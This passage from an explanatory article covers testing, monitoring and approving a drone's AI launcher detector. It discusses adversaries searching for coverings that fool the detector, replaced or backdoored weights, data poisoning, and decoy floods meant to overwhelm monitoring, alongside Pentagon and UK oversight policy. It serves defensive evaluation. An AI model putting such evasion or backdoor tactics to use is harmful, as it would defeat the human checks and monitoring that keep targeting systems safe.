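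The calculation is valid only if the pictures are independent and resemble those the drone will take. If the 300 pictures show only ten launchers from slightly different angles, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials. Ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. Suppose the developers train ten versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and test each on a new set of 300 pictures. The chance that at least one version has no failures is about 40%. If they submit only that version, its perfect score is much weaker evidence than it seems, so the official should ask how many versions they tested.

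Even a well-designed random test only measures how often the detector fails by chance, whereas an attacker searches for failures. Suppose one covering in 1,000 hides a launcher from the detector. A test with 300 random coverings has a 74% chance of finding no failures. An enemy with a copy of the detector's weights can try coverings on a computer until one works, which takes 1,000 attempts on average, and then put that covering on every launcher. If it also works outdoors, the detector could miss nearly all of them.

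A red-team exercise can show whether a team with a certain amount of skill, time and access misled the detector. The official needs to know those conditions, because a failed attack by four people who had the weights for three weeks is much stronger evidence that the detector is hard to mislead than a failed attack by one person in an afternoon. Under the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the secretary of defense can't eliminate certain red teams that support operational testing without a certification to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

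### Drift, attack or fault

Once the detector is in use, the ground station can count the vehicles the detector reports but not the ones it misses. Suppose launchers made up 4% of the reported vehicles in February and 2% in March. The cause may be drift, such as melting snow, or a dirty lens. The enemy may have started using patterned sheets, or an intruder may have replaced the weights. It's also possible that half the launchers have left and the detector is working correctly.

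The developers can narrow this down with a few checks. They can compare the hash of the weights on the drone with the signed hash. They can run a fixed set of stored pictures through the detector and compare the results with those from the day of approval. They can also park one of their own launchers in the open and fly the drone over it.

| Cause | Hash of the weights | Answers on stored pictures | Launcher parked in the open | Where detections fall |
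|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting snow | Matches | Same | Missed more often | Wherever the snow has gone |
| Patterned sheets | Matches | Same | Found as usual | Where the enemy uses sheets |
| Replaced weights | Doesn't match | Probably different | May be missed | On every drone with the new file |
| Dirty lens | Matches | Same | Missed more often | On one drone |
| Launchers have left | Matches | Same | Found as usual | Where the launchers used to be |

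None of these checks can show whether launchers have left or patterned sheets are hiding them from the detector. To find out, people have to look at a random sample of the drone's pictures without seeing the detector's results. The checks can also miss a backdoor that was already in the weights when the developers signed them.

A regular sample can also show when to investigate. Suppose staff label 200 random pictures of vehicles a week, and the detector normally gets 10% of them wrong. An alarm set to go off at 30 or more errors would go off by chance about once a year. If the error rate doubled to 20%, there would be a 97% chance of an alarm in the first week. If it rose only to 12%, the alarm would go off in about one week in eight. An attack that hides only launchers might never set it off, because very few of the 200 pictures may show one, so staff should record launchers separately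 and investigate every one the detector missed.

An enemy can also attack the monitoring. DoD warns of floods of false data and of queries meant to make monitoring more expensive. If decoys cause 5,000 alerts a day and staff can check only 500, each genuine alert has a one-in-ten chance of being checked. Grouping alerts by place would help, since 300 alerts from one field may all come from the same decoys.

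DoD requires a review of security controls at least once a year and scans whenever a team adds a model. It leaves CDAO and system owners to decide how often to check performance and what scores are acceptable. Officials can accept the risk of not monitoring a system if they record their reasons and get an exception to policy. Accepting that risk would be hard to justify for a system that helps choose targets.

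### Going back, retraining and working without the system

The quickest remedy is to go back to a model from before the damage, if the team kept one. DoD notes that containers make this easier. If someone altered the labels in March, the February version is the newest one the developers can trust, although it may not recognise vehicles the enemy has introduced since. Older versions still have valid signatures, so an attacker could try to make the drones load one with a known weakness. The drones should accept an older version only with a newly signed order.

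If the enemy has changed the scene, the February version will probably miss the same patterned sheets. The developers then have to photograph launchers under the sheets, label the pictures, retrain the model, compress it, test it again and update the evidence. RAND estimates that this could take days or weeks. DoD wants teams to define the conditions for retraining before they deploy a model, so they don't have to argue about them during an attack. Teams should also keep a copy of the suspect weights and the logs for investigators.

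Meanwhile, the unit has to work without the detector. Suppose six drones each record ten hours of video a day and an analyst can watch six hours attentively. The unit would need ten analysts to replace the detector. With only four, it could cover 40% of the footage and would have to choose which roads to watch. The drones normally send only labels and probabilities, so the unit would also need a radio link that can carry video, or someone would have to collect the recordings after each flight.

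The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how hard it can be to remove a model that people already use. The Pentagon set a six-month phaseout for the company's tools, but a memo of 6 March 2026 allowed exemptions for critical work "where no viable alternative exists" (Reuters' *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026)). Units that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said most vendors would struggle to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain. After a cyberattack, a unit might have to stop using a model within hours, so it should practise this.

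### The board that can waive requirements

In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly. The board can waive requirements not set by statute and escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. The strategy lists authorisations, testing, certification, contracting and hiring among the possible obstacles.

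According to the strategy, military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Pete Hegseth, the department's head, has said that barriers to data sharing, authorisation and testing are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" (Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). Delay can harm security because an old model keeps weaknesses that its successor may have fixed, and engineers who fill in the same forms for five offices have less time for testing.

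But the strategy also calls for the latest commercial models to reach troops within 30 days of their public release. Test results for one model are weak evidence about the next, so testers must restart their count of clean trials with every release. Thirty days may be enough to repeat automatic tests, but it leaves little time for a red team to study a new model and for its developers to fix what the team finds.

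A 2026 legal commentary, *Governance as a “Blocker”*, argues that the strategy turns oversight from a minimum standard into a negotiable exception, and that contracts allowing "any lawful use" shift responsibility for managing risk from suppliers to the government. That would make the Pentagon's own reviewers more important, but the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

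Waiving a duplicate form would do much less harm than waiving a test for backdoors. The risk management framework rests largely on a department instruction, so the board could probably waive parts of it, though not the duties in federal information-security law. The board doesn't seem to have made any decision public by late 2026, so outsiders can't tell which kind of requirement it has waived, if any.

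The Pentagon is also looking for ways to approve systems faster without waivers. On 27 October 2026 the under secretary, Emil Michael, ordered a study of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. It will examine whether one authorisation could serve several parts of the department (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*).

### What Congress ordered

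The 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025 and contains nearly two dozen AI provisions. Many aim to speed up the use of AI while others require standards for it, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. Three sections deal most directly with the security of military AI:

| Section | What the Pentagon has to do | Deadline | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt a department-wide policy on AI security | 16 June 2026 | No public policy found |
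| 1512 | Report to Congress on current practices and gaps | 31 August 2026 | No public report found |
| 1513 | Update Congress on a security framework for AI that it buys | 16 June 2026 | Deadline passed, no public update found |
| 1515 | Add AI to cybersecurity training | 18 December 2026 | Officials have described plans |

The committees don't have to publish the two reports, so the Pentagon may have sent them to Congress privately. The training requirement covers the armed forces and civilian employees. In November, a senior official called AI a "fundamental requirement" in training for cybersecurity staff, a much smaller group (Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*).

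U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists threats the policy must cover, including prompt injection, stolen models and model files that run hostile code. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) adds data poisoning and counterfeit parts, and requires the strictest protection for the most capable systems. Neither list includes changes to what a camera sees, although the wording could cover them. Section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to weigh security against any slowdown in AI development, so contractors will have some basis for arguing against expensive controls.

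Other sections affect approval more directly. The Congressional Research Service reports that section 1521 sets deadlines for officials who authorise cloud services. Section 1532 bans AI from companies such as DeepSeek and from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but allows case-by-case waivers. The detector's developers would therefore have to check the origin of their starting model. Section 1533 creates a team to set standards for testing AI models. Those standards could help officials, since DoD's guide doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

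A House Armed Services Committee draft for fiscal 2027 would create a Pentagon programme to report, track and repair AI incidents and vulnerabilities. If the draft becomes law, an official deciding whether to approve a vehicle detector might be able to find out how similar ones have failed.

### The British approach

The UK Ministry of Defence used to have specialist accreditors approve the security of its systems. Since 2023 it has been replacing accreditation with a policy called Secure by Design, under which the senior person responsible for delivering a system also answers for its cyber risk throughout its life. JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI, adds requirements for AI, including senior officers who oversee its responsible use.

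The British arrangement gives the decision to someone who knows the system well and will still be responsible for it if something goes wrong. But that person has a delivery date to meet. If the detector still missed launchers under patterned sheets two weeks before a major exercise, they would be judging a fault in their own programme. A Pentagon authorising official may know less about the detector but has less to lose by refusing it. The Army's memo on NGC2 is some evidence for keeping approval separate from delivery, because the official who called the prototype "very high risk" was responsible for authorising it, not delivering it.
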